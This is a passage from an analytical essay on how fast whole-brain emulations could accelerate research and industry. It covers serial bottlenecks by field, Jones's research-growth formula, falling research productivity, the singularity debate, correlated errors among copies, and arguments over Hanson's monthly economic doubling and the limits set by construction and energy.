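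A model can often leave out details and still give the right answer. Astronomers can calculate centuries of eclipses in moments because almost nothing about the Moon except its motion affects the result. An emulation at k = 1,000 would itself be a model of living tissue that ran a thousand times faster than the original and still reproduced what mattered. If such emulations exist, useful models of biology don't have to be slow.

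*Think Twice* argues that if engineers can copy a brain, they can also copy simpler objects and study the copies at enormous speed. This doesn't follow for drug research. An emulator has to reproduce how neurons signal to one another and learn. It doesn't need to simulate what an unfamiliar drug does to a liver, and its designers would have good reason to leave that out.

To predict the effects of a new substance, researchers may have to simulate individual atoms. Each step of such a simulation typically covers about two millionths of a billionth of a second, so simulating one second takes 500 trillion steps. Even at a million steps per second, it would take 16 years to simulate one second of a single protein's motion, so Kelly is right that reality is faster than simulation at this level of detail.

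In another 2023 post, *Bandgaps, Brains, and Bioweapons*, titotal explains that physicists know the equations that govern electrons in matter, but the work needed to solve them exactly grows exponentially with the number of electrons. On a grid with ten points in each direction, describing n electrons together takes 10^(3n) numbers, so each additional electron requires a thousand times more memory. The 26 electrons in one iron atom would take 10^78 numbers, comparable to the number of atoms in the observable universe.

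Physicists use approximations, which work well for some properties and badly for others. A common method often greatly underestimates the band gap, which helps determine how a material conducts electricity. Researchers learn which approximations to trust by comparing their results with measurements. Fast thinkers might well invent better approximations, but they would need measurements to check those too.

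Computation can still replace a slow experiment with a quick prediction when researchers have already collected a large amount of relevant data. In 2008 Kelly quoted with disbelief a scenario in which an AI masters protein folding within hours. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods, without simulating the motion of their atoms. It had learned from some 170,000 structures that experimenters had determined over half a century. Most questions in biology have no comparable data set.

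### From mathematics to particle physics

The advantage of a fast mind therefore varies enormously between fields. The durations below are illustrative.

| Field | A typical test | Calendar time | Subjective wait at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | computer check of a proof | 10 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| Software | full set of automatic tests | 10 minutes | 1 week |
| Materials science | making and measuring a sample | 1 week | 19 years |
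| Drug development | clinical trial | 1 year | 1,000 years |
| Particle physics | new collider | 15 years | 15,000 years |

Mathematics comes closest to Kelly's thinkism, because a mathematician can check most arguments by thinking. That puts f close to 1, so the speed-up could approach k. Software has a lower limit, because ordinary computers would not speed up along with the programmer. If building and testing a program take up 10% of a project, fast programmers can finish the project at most ten times faster, unless they write smaller programs or find ways to test less. A reader of Greenblatt and Lifland added that a computer can test whether a chess program has improved, but only people can judge whether a word processor has.

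In materials science, the speed-up depends heavily on how often a calculation can replace a physical sample. Even without a breakthrough in simulation, a speed-up of ten times or more seems plausible, because automated laboratories could make and measure many samples at once and careful planning could reduce the number needed. This would require a lot of equipment. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues more generally that much research may need laboratories and technical equipment as well as researchers.

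Fast minds and computers might choose a drug molecule very quickly, but testing it can require watching patients for years. For treatments with large and early effects, better candidates would mean fewer failed trials and shorter successful ones. Ageing, Kelly's own example, is much harder, because showing directly that a treatment lets people of 80 live to 120 would take 40 years. A blood test that predicted lifespan might give an answer sooner, but researchers would first have to show that it still did so in people who had taken the treatment.

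Particle physics has the longest waits. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, and experimenters found it in 2012, using a collider that took 15 years to go from approval to its first collisions. A commenter on *Think Twice* chose the same collider as the best current example of a slow part holding back the rest, because accelerators have improved far more slowly than computer chips. Emulated physicists could spend subjective centuries re-examining recorded collisions and might find something that everyone else had missed. But if a particle is too heavy for existing colliders to produce, they would have to wait for a bigger collider to see it directly.

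## How much additional copies of a mind contribute

An emulation's owner could run more copies of it instead of running it faster. But a million researchers don't usually make a million times as much progress as one. Some repeat what others are doing, the easy discoveries run out, and large groups spend much of their time keeping one another informed.

### A formula for research

The economist Charles Jones uses a formula that allows for both duplicated work and the exhaustion of easy ideas:

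growth rate of knowledge = θ × L^λ × A^(−β).

- A is the stock of knowledge, which economists usually measure by how productive it makes workers or machines.
- L is the number of researchers working at the same time.
- θ is a constant that sets the overall level of research productivity.
- λ is the duplication penalty. At λ = 1 there is no penalty, and lower values mean that researchers repeat or obstruct one another's work more.
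- β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, the next 1% improvement is always as easy as the last.

If λ is 0.5, 10,000 times as many researchers make knowledge grow 100 times faster, since 10,000^0.5 = 100. If λ is 0.75, it grows 1,000 times faster. With a million times as many researchers, knowledge would grow 1,000 times faster if λ is 0.5 and about 32,000 times faster if λ is 0.75. Economists have no firm estimate of λ, and it probably differs from field to field.

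Doubling the world's 12 million researchers would speed up progress by 41% if λ is 0.5, or 68% if it is 0.75. A 10,000-fold increase is out of reach for science as a whole, because it would take 120 billion emulations running in real time. But in a field with only 100 specialists, a million emulations would be a 10,000-fold increase.

Human researchers duplicate work partly because they compete and keep secrets. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day. A single owner could raise λ by giving each emulation a different part of a problem. But copies of one person would tend to have the same idea at the same time, which would lower λ.

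### When the easy ideas run out

Suppose that knowledge grows by 1% a year, and that having 10,000 times more researchers raises this to 100% a year. Growth stays at 100% a year if ideas never get harder to find, but slows quickly if β is 3.

| Years after the increase | Knowledge if β = 0 | Knowledge if β = 3 | Growth rate if β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% a year |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 25% a year |
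| 10 | 22,000 | 3.1 | 3.2% a year |
| 33 | 200 trillion | 4.6 | 1% a year |

After 33 years, the enlarged workforce makes no faster progress than the original one did at the start, and knowledge has increased less than fivefold.

Ideas also get harder to find for the emulations' human rivals, so this difficulty limits how far the emulations get but doesn't remove their lead. In the formula, the stock of knowledge after t years depends on L^λ × t. One year of work by the enlarged workforce therefore achieves what the original workforce would achieve in 100 years, whatever β is. If the human workforce kept growing by 4.4% a year, it would need about 53 years to match the emulations' first year.

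### Falling research productivity

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and two other economists measured research productivity, which they define as the growth rate in a field divided by the number of researchers. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Chip makers now need more than 18 times as many researchers for each doubling as they did in the early 1970s.

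Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) found in a working paper that research productivity fell by an average of 6.8% a year for chips, and by about 5% a year for crop yields and for deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85% of the companies in their sample. Across the American economy, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s while growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital) has slowed slightly, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. According to the blog Nintil, a follow-up by Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund found similar declines in China and Germany.

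These figures give an estimate of β. If λ is 1, research productivity falls by β% each time A rises by 1%. Research productivity for chips fell by 6.8% a year while chip density grew by about 35%, so β for chips is 6.8/35, or about 0.2. In the whole economy, research productivity fell by 5.1% a year while total factor productivity grew by less than 2%, so β is about 3. Each doubling of chip density reduced research productivity much less than a doubling of total factor productivity did, but chip density doubled many more times.

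The simple measure attributes the whole decline to ideas getting harder to find, but part of it may be due to duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, an 18-fold increase in chip researchers is only a 4.2-fold increase in effective effort. Research productivity in chips then fell by a factor of 4.2, and in the whole economy by about 8.5 instead of 41. The cause matters for emulations because a few very fast ones would avoid losses from duplication but could not make ideas easier to find.

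Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* also disputes the benchmark, objecting that after about 25 doublings, the next one adds over 30 million times as many transistors as the first did. That took a few dozen times more researchers, so it would be odd to conclude that ideas are harder to find. Each researcher now adds far more transistors than one did in 1970. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Their data show that a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain a constant percentage rate of improvement, but not that researchers are running out of things to discover.

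### Crowded fields

Researchers in a larger field might also be worse at recognising each other's discoveries. In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans examined about 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014, covering 241 subjects and 1.8 billion citations. They found that when a field published more papers in a year, a larger share of citations went to already famous papers, and the list of most-cited papers changed less from year to year.

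In electrical and electronic engineering, for example, the most-cited 0.1% of papers received 1.5% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7% when it published 100,000. Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers turn to well-known works, so new ideas rarely get the sustained attention they need to replace old ones.

Citations are an imperfect guide to progress. Scientists may keep citing an old paper because it is right, or out of habit when they are building on something newer. Fields also tend to grow as they mature, so age may explain some of the apparent effect of size. But the proposed mechanism would apply to emulations. Running the whole community faster wouldn't help, since papers would arrive faster too. Each additional copy would write papers as well as read them, so a million copies would need a better way than today's journals to decide what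 deserves attention.

### Thorstad's argument and the replies

David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) uses falling research productivity to argue against the idea that AI systems could improve themselves until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad, a philosopher, compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. He cites drug development, in which a billion dollars of research yielded more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Costlier trials and stricter regulation explain some of that drop.

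Thorstad argues that cleverer researchers would also face this problem, because new ideas become harder to find as the easier ones are used up. Even a small fall in research productivity would add up over many rounds of self-improvement. He also denies that intelligence grows in proportion to computing power. In chess, Go, weather prediction and several other tasks, exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in performance.

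Bostrom suggested that progress could be rapid just after the first emulation, since engineers could scan other people and simplify the brain model to run it faster. In a brief discussion of emulations, Thorstad accepts that the first improvements might come quickly, but sees no reason why they should continue long enough to produce a superintelligence. Bostrom himself expected the returns to diminish fairly soon.

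Toby Walsh makes a similar argument, borrowing the phrase "complexity brake" from Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft. As scientists study a natural system in more depth, they need more specialised knowledge to understand it, so the problems may get harder faster than the problem-solvers get better.

Thorstad notes that his claim is about how much progress a fixed amount of research buys, so it places no limit on the amount of research. The main reply is that the number of digital researchers could grow faster than ideas get harder to find. Suppose that A now stands for the efficiency of the emulation software, so that doubling A allows the same computers to run twice as many emulations. L is then proportional to A, and the formula becomes

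growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β).

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, even though each improvement is harder than the last, and slows down if λ is smaller. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, states the same condition in words: growth accelerates if doubling the research effort on AI algorithms at least doubles their quality. The article reports a good chance that past algorithmic research exceeded this threshold, though it may have fallen short.

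Chip density, the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, is far above the threshold. With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, doubling the research effort would eventually raise density 32-fold. The American economy is well below the threshold, since β is about 3 and λ is at most 1. Falling research productivity is therefore compatible with either acceleration or stagnation. But density can't grow indefinitely. Thorstad points out that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and denser chips help only once they are built. Improvements in emulation software are also limited, because programmers will eventually have removed every detail of the brain that the mind doesn't need.

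Tom Davidson, of the research institute Forethought, and a co-author defend the hypothesis of rapid progress in *Rebooting the singularity*. They distinguish a strong version from a weaker one that they consider better supported and almost as worrying for safety, and they model mathematically when fast growth occurs. A reader found an error in one estimate of the ratio λ/β, and the co-author agreed that the 90% range should run from 0.82 to 2.42. This range includes the threshold of 1, so the estimate doesn't settle whether growth would speed up or slow down. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* dismisses the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable but takes seriously the possibility of large changes in a short time.

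Emulations could outmatch humanity without any mind becoming cleverer, so they could do it without satisfying either version of the hypothesis. Thorstad's argument is much stronger against the further claim that emulations would invent minds vastly better than their own and keep improving them.

### The cost of coordination

Fred Brooks managed the development of an operating system at IBM in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The experienced staff have to stop and train the newcomers, somebody has to divide the work again, and everyone has more colleagues to consult.

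A group of n people who all need to talk to each other has n(n − 1)/2 channels. Ten people have 45 channels, a thousand have 499,500, and a million have about 500 billion. Suppose that each person spends 1% of a working week, or 24 minutes, on each colleague. A group of 50 then spends almost half its time talking and does the work of about 25 people. Adding more people reduces the total work done, and a group of 101 has no time left for work.

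Organisations avoid this by limiting who talks to whom. If each manager supervises ten people, 111,111 managers can connect a million workers, and each worker only needs to talk to their own manager. But a message between two workers in distant branches may pass through 11 managers, any of whom may misunderstand it or decide it isn't important. This structure suits work that can be divided cleanly in advance, but it suits research less well because researchers often don't know whose results they will need.

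A famous attempt to combine thousands of minds on one intellectual task was the 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, and the World Team, which anyone could join by voting on a Microsoft website. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. They had about a day to discuss each move, four young players recommended moves, and the team played the move with the most votes.

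One of the advisers, 15-year-old Irina Krush, proposed a new idea on the tenth move. She collected the analysis that other players posted in the forum and combined it with her own in a growing tree of variations. Most voters followed her recommendations for the next 40 moves. Near the end of the game, her advice on one move arrived too late for the organisers to display it, and the crowd chose a move that lost quickly. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

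The World Team played far better against Kasparov than Krush or almost any other member could have played alone, because its members could divide a position into separate lines of play, post what they found, and check each other's work. A simple vote without the forum would probably have produced the moves of an average player. Even so, Kasparov beat 50,000 weaker players. The result is weak evidence about crowds in general, since it was only one game, Kasparov had the first move, and many members used chess programs. A team of 50,000 copies of Kasparov would have no weak players, but they would all share his blind spots.

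### Errors that copies share

When a group averages its judgements, mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Mistakes that everybody makes remain. Suppose that N people each estimate a quantity, that each estimate has an error variance v (the average squared error, if estimates are not systematically too high or low), and that any two people's errors have a correlation r. The variance of the average is

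v × (r + (1 − r)/N).

The second term shrinks towards zero as N increases, but the first does not. At r = 0.6, two people reduce the variance by 20%, ten by 36% and a hundred by 39.6%, and no number of people can reduce it by more than 40%. A million such judgements therefore reduce the variance less than two independent ones, which would halve it.

Nobody knows what r would be for copies of one person. Two copies that started in the same state, received the same question and ran without randomness would give the same answer, so r would be 1. It would fall as the copies read different books and worked on different problems, but they would still share a temperament and an early education. Averaging the answers of three different people whose errors had a correlation of 0.2 would reduce the variance by 53%, more than averaging any number of copies could at r = 0.6.

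The copies might still give better answers if their original was a much better judge. If the original's error variance was half that of each of the three people, a large group of copies would have a variance of 0.3v, compared with 0.47v for the three. The best arrangement is to copy several good judges. If an owner made 50 copies of each of 20 people, with a correlation of 0.6 between copies of the same person and 0.2 between different people, the variance would fall to 0.22v. That is almost as low as for a thousand different people, and scanning 20 people would be much cheaper.

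Lu Hong and Scott Page made a well-known case for diversity in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). Their simulated problem-solvers searched for the highest number on a ring of 2,000 random numbers. Each used its own short list of jumps, such as 3, 7 and 12 places ahead, and stopped when none led to a higher number. In a group, when one member got stuck, another continued from there. Groups of ten chosen at random averaged about 94.5 out of 100, while groups of the ten best individuals averaged 92.6. The best individuals used similar jumps, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

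Hong and Page also proved a theorem that, under certain conditions, a random group of problem-solvers will almost certainly beat a group of the best ones. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson called this a misuse of mathematics. She found an error in the theorem and argued that the corrected version was trivial. Its assumptions guarantee that wherever one problem-solver gets stuck, someone in the pool can find an improvement. The "best" group consists of copies of the single best problem-solver, so it gets stuck wherever that one does. She also attributed the simulation's result to randomness rather than to diversity as most people understand it.

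Thompson's criticism makes Hong and Page's theorem a poor argument for hiring a varied staff, since real companies don't choose between random applicants and clones. But that comparison fits emulations unusually well. Copies that follow one fixed method gain nothing by taking turns. Human copies, however, could notice that they were stuck and learn another method, which the problem-solvers in the theorem could not do.

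Shared errors also matter less when answers are easy to check. A thousand copies looking for a proof need to try different approaches, but if one finds it, the other 999 failures do no harm. When copies forecast the outcome of a war, nobody can pick out the best forecast in time, so the copies have to rely on a consensus that may be wrong.

### What copies do better than colleagues

Copying an emulation also copies its training, an advantage that no human organisation can match. A scientist may spend ten years learning a speciality and 30 years using it, so a quarter of that time is training. An emulation's owner could train one emulation for ten years and then copy it to make a thousand experts. The economist Benjamin Jones has documented that as knowledge accumulates, inventors are older when they obtain their first patents, and they work in larger teams because each person knows a smaller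 part of the subject. Copying would help with this problem, because one emulation could spend 20 subjective years learning two specialities and every copy would then know both.

The owner can also copy the most capable people instead of hiring. In a discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, the paper's co-author imagined duplicating Ava, a talented machine-learning researcher. A company that hires engineers draws from a limited pool, so later hires will tend to be worse than Ava. Her copies would start with only her ideas, but they could retrain and find new ones. A critic agreed that the first few copies would add about as much as she did, but he expected many more to create a "groupthink factory" in which nobody questioned Ava's mistakes. Both were guessing, because no company has staffed itself with copies of one person.

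Copies also avoid some of the overhead Brooks described. If a programmer halfway through a project makes ten copies of herself, nobody has to train them. They know the code, remember why she rejected each alternative, and understand her hasty notes. They also know how reliable her work is and what she is likely to skip when tired, so they need fewer meetings and less checking. Hanson expects owners to make many such copies for tasks of a few hours, after which the copies would end or retire.

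Copies begin with the same knowledge, but each learns separately from then on. After one working day, a thousand copies have a thousand days of separate experience, and nobody knows how to merge their memories. If each writes a report that takes one minute to read, reading all of them takes almost 17 hours. Copying therefore helps most when the task is short and the result is brief, such as the location of a fault in a program. Over a project lasting years, the copies gradually become more like ordinary colleagues, although they may still trust one another more than strangers would.

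### One fast mind or a thousand ordinary ones

An owner could run either one emulation at 1,000 times human speed or 1,000 emulations at human speed. For work that divides perfectly, the choice makes no difference. If inspecting a record takes one minute at human speed, either option would get through 10 million records in about a week of nonstop work.

The fast mind is much better at serial work, in which each step depends on the one before. It finishes a ten-year chain of reasoning in less than four days, while a thousand ordinary minds still need ten years. Most projects mix serial and parallel work, and by Amdahl's law the serial part limits how much additional minds can speed them up. If a tenth of a one-year project is serial, the thousand minds finish it in about 37 days, while the fast mind takes under nine hours.

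Jones's formula gives the same ranking for research that requires only thought. Running a mind k times faster multiplies the rate of progress by k, because a mind that remembers its earlier work has no reason to repeat it, but running N copies multiplies the rate by only N^λ. The table compares three ways of using 1,000 person-years per calendar year with one researcher working in real time.

| Speed factor k | Number N | Rate if λ = 0.5 | Rate if λ = 0.75 |
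|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 20 | 224 | 473 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 32 | 178 |

The formula leaves out two advantages of numbers. A lone mind at k = 1,000 might decline mentally long before the calendar year ended, whereas each of a thousand minds at ordinary speed would age only one year. The thousand could also be copies of many different people, who would not all share the same blind spots.

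The middle row may be the most realistic choice, since running one emulation at k = 1,000 could cost far more than running 20 at k = 50. Emulations of 20 different people would each live 50 subjective years per calendar year, about the length of a career. They would have only 190 pairwise communication channels and could catch one another's mistakes.

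## How fast emulations could expand factories, energy and computers

A team of fast emulations might design a power station in an afternoon, but at today's pace builders would still need years to build it. How much emulations could achieve outside their computers depends on how quickly existing factories, power stations and chip plants can be used to build more.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes that an em economy would double every month. The human economy doubles about every 15 years, according to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, *Reason*'s review of the book.

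| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 5% | 10% |
| 1 year | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 1 month | 4,096-fold | 16.8 million-fold |

Hanson's main reason is that factories could make workers. This matters because labour is probably the only key input that an economy cannot now expand in step with its own growth, as Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* argues. If a country doubled its factories today, it would lack the workers to staff the new ones. An em economy could staff them with copied minds and manufactured robots, then use the extra output to build more factories.

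### Two arguments for monthly doubling

In a 2016 review on Econlib, Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, quotes both of Hanson's arguments for the one-month figure. One is that some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. Such a printer could copy itself within a week if the other half took equally long, or in five weeks if it took ten times longer. Hanson infers that present manufacturing could copy itself in a few weeks to a few months.

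These printers make only the easier half of their own parts, though, such as plastic brackets and gears. Their motors and chips come from factories that are far harder to copy than a printer. An economy that copies itself has to copy those factories too, along with the mines and power stations that supply them.

Hanson's other argument extrapolates from history. *Economics Of The Singularity*, his article in IEEE Spectrum, reports that output doubled about every 900 years for most of the past 7,000 years. It now doubles every 15 years, so industry made growth about 60 times faster. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to three months. Hanson puts the doubling time of the earlier foraging era at roughly 250,000 years, and a jump as large as the one from foraging to farming would cut today's 15 years to about three weeks. His own range for the next doubling time is one week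 to one month.

Two past jumps are very little to extrapolate from, and Hanson calls this a weak clue. The jumps show that growth rates have changed enormously before, but not that emulations would cause the next change. Hanson also found that growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003, so there is no recent sign of another jump.

Monthly doubling of physical output also couldn't last long on Earth. People use about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth receives about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use doubled every month, it would equal that sunlight after 13 months and exceed it about 2,000-fold after two years. But a commenter on Hanson's blog calculated that an economy growing at that rate could surround the Sun with solar cells in about two years. The value of output could keep growing for longer if computers became more efficient. Hanson expects the em era to last only a year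 or two before something else replaces it.

### Caplan's bottlenecks

Caplan calls monthly doubling the craziest claim in the book. He expects hundreds of bottlenecks, including zoning rules, regulation of any technology that threatens those in power, and shortages of natural resources and good sites. If emulations did any crucial task badly, ordinary people would have to do it at their usual pace. He would be amazed if an em economy even doubled the world's growth rate, which would shorten the doubling time to seven or eight years. In a later Econlib summary, he says the world economy will never double in a year, let alone a month.

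Hanson replies in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* that the same reasoning would have ruled out the jumps to farming and industry. Obstacles probably delayed both eras, but people eventually overcame them. He expects regulation to delay the em era too, and his book is mainly about what happens afterwards. A city or nation would have a strong motive to remove the obstacles if that might let it dominate the world. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, he adds that standard growth models allow much faster growth once factories can make substitutes for workers.

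In a rejoinder on Econlib, Caplan wrote that monthly doubling means overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", because bigger and faster changes meet more obstacles. He predicted that at least 95% of economists who study growth empirically would agree with him, but he cited no survey.

Caplan's list combines institutional obstacles with physical ones. A legislature can quickly abolish a zoning rule, but it can't increase the amount of copper in the ground. Hanson's reply works best against rules, since only one country has to relax them. That country might still lack something essential. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so a permissive country elsewhere would have to import those machines or spend years learning to build them.

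Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on Caplan's summary, asked which part of the infrastructure no amount of technology could double in a year. Caplan had listed kinds of bottleneck but given no figures for them.

### Weak links in production

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made a general version of Caplan's point in 2019, when they argued that whatever is essential but hard to improve can hold back growth, however productive everything else becomes. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks "weak links" and try to measure how much they matter.

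Suppose that data centres need chips, buildings and power connections, each accounting for a third of the cost. If the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.5, the output of data centres is

3 / (1/chips + 1/buildings + 1/power),

with each input set to 1 at the start. If emulations make chips and buildings a thousand times more plentiful but leave power unchanged, output rises only to 2.99. If power has no substitute at all, output stays at 1 and the extra chips sit in a warehouse.

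In general, when tasks that account for a share s of output become infinitely productive, total output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3. At that value, infinite productivity in a third of the economy, their rough figure for the share made up of all cognitive work, raises output by less than a fifth, and infinite productivity in 95% of the economy raises it only about 3.6-fold.

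Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gets a much larger figure from a similar case. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. The two results differ because the formula above holds the amount of other work constant, so workers who lose their jobs to machines contribute nothing. Binder moves them all to the remaining task, which then has 20 times as many people. The real figure depends on how quickly displaced workers can retrain, for example from accountant to electrician. Emulations might help by coaching them through an earpiece.

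Jones and Tonetti also simulate two futures. If automation continues at the pace typical of American business since 1950, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than on the existing trend. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. The results are preliminary, and the historical estimates of which tasks machines took over come from queries to ChatGPT, a method they call heroic. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than even the faster simulation assumes, and so expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

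Jones (2026) says in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Emulations could do this more abruptly than the AI systems he has in mind, which may learn some of a job's tasks but not others. An emulated electrician would already know the whole job and lack only a body. If engineers could build a robot as dexterous as a person, emulations could take over nearly every task that now needs human labour, leaving machines, materials, energy and time as the remaining weak links.

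### Robots that build robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates how fast physical production could grow if AI made cognitive labour cheap and abundant. It starts with people doing manual work under AI direction. Better instruction might double each worker's output, better management might triple a firm's, and former office workers might double the manual workforce. Together these changes would raise physical output about tenfold. That estimate is probably too high, because output wouldn't rise in proportion to labour without more machines and materials.

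Robots would then replace the manual workers and build more robots. Forethought estimates the initial doubling time in two ways:

- **Factory output.** American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. At that rate, equipment could produce its own value in about two years. Better management could shorten this to a year or less.
- **Robot earnings.** A robot costing $100,000 that worked day and night might do $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. The need to build new factories quickly raises the estimate to between one and two years, and savings on human planners and managers lower it again to about one.

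Binder reaches a similar figure with much more detailed data. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, he uses American government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. From these he calculates how fast the whole system could reproduce itself using present methods if machines did all the work. If it reinvested everything, it would double in nine months to 1.2 years. If people consumed a realistic share of the output, doubling would take 1.2 to 2.2 years. The agreement with Forethought is weaker evidence than it seems, because Binder helped suggest Forethought's factory method.

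His figures are enough to answer Caplan's point about natural resources, at least for the first several doublings. Miners would need two or three times as much equipment to extract copper, nickel, lead and zinc from poorer ores, but mining is such a small part of the economy that this would barely slow growth. Oil is a bigger problem, because building four times today's stock of equipment and structures would use up most of the remaining oil. If the economy switched to solar and nuclear power at present costs, it would take closer to two years to double.

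Growth would also start slowly, because the United States makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools for rapid growth, and expanding electricity production takes a lot of equipment. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder estimates that energy production would take four or five years to double for the first time and about half as long to double again. One reader who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, remarked that these analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is.

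### The price of an emulated worker

Binder's calculation assumes cheap AI. In his central case, one server with eight graphics processors costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and does the work of about 130 people. An emulation that needs 20,000 processors, the central figure in the 2026 hardware estimate, would occupy 2,500 such servers, costing about $1.1 billion. At k = 5 and 12 hours of work per subjective day, the emulation would do the work of about 11 people.

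That comes to almost $100 million for each worker replaced, about 3,000 times as much as in Binder's pessimistic case. He accepts that growth could slow considerably if computing cost 1,000 times more than he assumes, but he expects the cost to fall. Emulations running on 2026 hardware therefore could not drive an industrial boom. They could direct human workers or design better machines, but factory owners would hire people for manual work.

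Chip production would probably still limit growth even after prices fell. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* suspected that it would be the main obstacle to doubling every year. Binder replied that chip-making equipment is only a small part of the total, so the economy could build far more of it in advance, though he conceded that his broad industry categories might hide the problem. Computers would be a much larger part of an em economy, because they would be its workforce.

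### How long things take to build

Emulations would experience construction as an extraordinarily long wait.

| Project | Start of work to operation | Subjective time at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's first Colossus data centre, Memphis | 4 months | 330 years |
| Tesla's car factory, Shanghai | 5½ months | 460 years |
| TSMC's first chip factory, Arizona | about 3½ years | 3,500 years |
| Vogtle 3 nuclear reactor, Georgia | over 10 years | 10,000 years |

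The data centre and the car factory were built exceptionally fast, and xAI started with an existing building. Large data centres more often take one and a half to three years, and most factories take one to two. Chip factories often take about two years in Taiwan and longer in Arizona. A solar farm may take less than a year. A gas-fired power station takes two or three years, and the developer may first wait several years for a turbine. Some of the difference between fast and slow projects comes from permits, lawsuits and inexperienced crews. Fast emulations could prepare better plans and catch mistakes early, and robots could work through the night.

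The remaining delays limit growth in a way that a simple model can show. Suppose that a dollar's worth of equipment makes a dollars' worth of new equipment each year, that nothing wears out, and that owners reinvest everything. If new equipment starts work only after a delay of L years, the growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−gL).

The table gives the value of a that each doubling time requires.

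| Delay before new equipment works | Needed to double yearly | Needed to double monthly |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.69 | 8.3 |
| 1 month | 0.73 | 17 |
| 3 months | 0.82 | 67 |
| 6 months | 0.98 | 532 |

Forethought's figures for American manufacturing give a value of about 0.5. Running factories day and night could perhaps double it, which would be enough for yearly doubling even with a six-month delay. Monthly doubling with a three-month delay would need equipment more than 130 times as productive as today's. Three months is also a short delay, since an advanced chip already spends about that long passing through a finished factory, and engineers usually allow concrete 28 days to reach its rated strength.

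So if cheap machines can do all the work, physics gives little support to Caplan's claim that the economy will never double in a year. His claim would depend on governments, owners and voters preventing it, which they might do. His doubts about monthly doubling are much better founded, because today's kinds of machines couldn't reproduce that fast whatever the law allowed.

Monthly doubling might still come later. Forethought expects robots' growth rate to double each time their number has doubled between one and five times, as manufacturers learn from experience. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, robots would be doubling every 23 days after 5.6 years, when there would be 4,096 times as many. If the growth rate doubles after every five, reaching that speed would take 9.4 years and a million-fold increase in robots. Robots can multiply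 this much because there are so few of them now. Power stations and factories start from a far larger base, and Forethought acknowledges that they might improve more slowly and limit the growth in robots.

### Small bodies for fast minds

A fast emulation would find a human-sized robot frustratingly slow to operate. If the robot takes one second to reach for a tool, the wait feels like almost 17 minutes to an emulation at k = 1,000. Hanson argues that fast minds need small bodies because larger bodies respond more slowly. In *Variations*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, he expects the natural size of em bodies to shrink as computing gets cheaper.

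If two limbs have the same shape and material, the longer one takes proportionately longer to bend and spring back, so a body that felt normal at k = 1,000 would be about 1,000 times shorter than a person, or 1.7 millimetres tall. Its mind could run on a computer several kilometres away and control the body without a noticeable delay.

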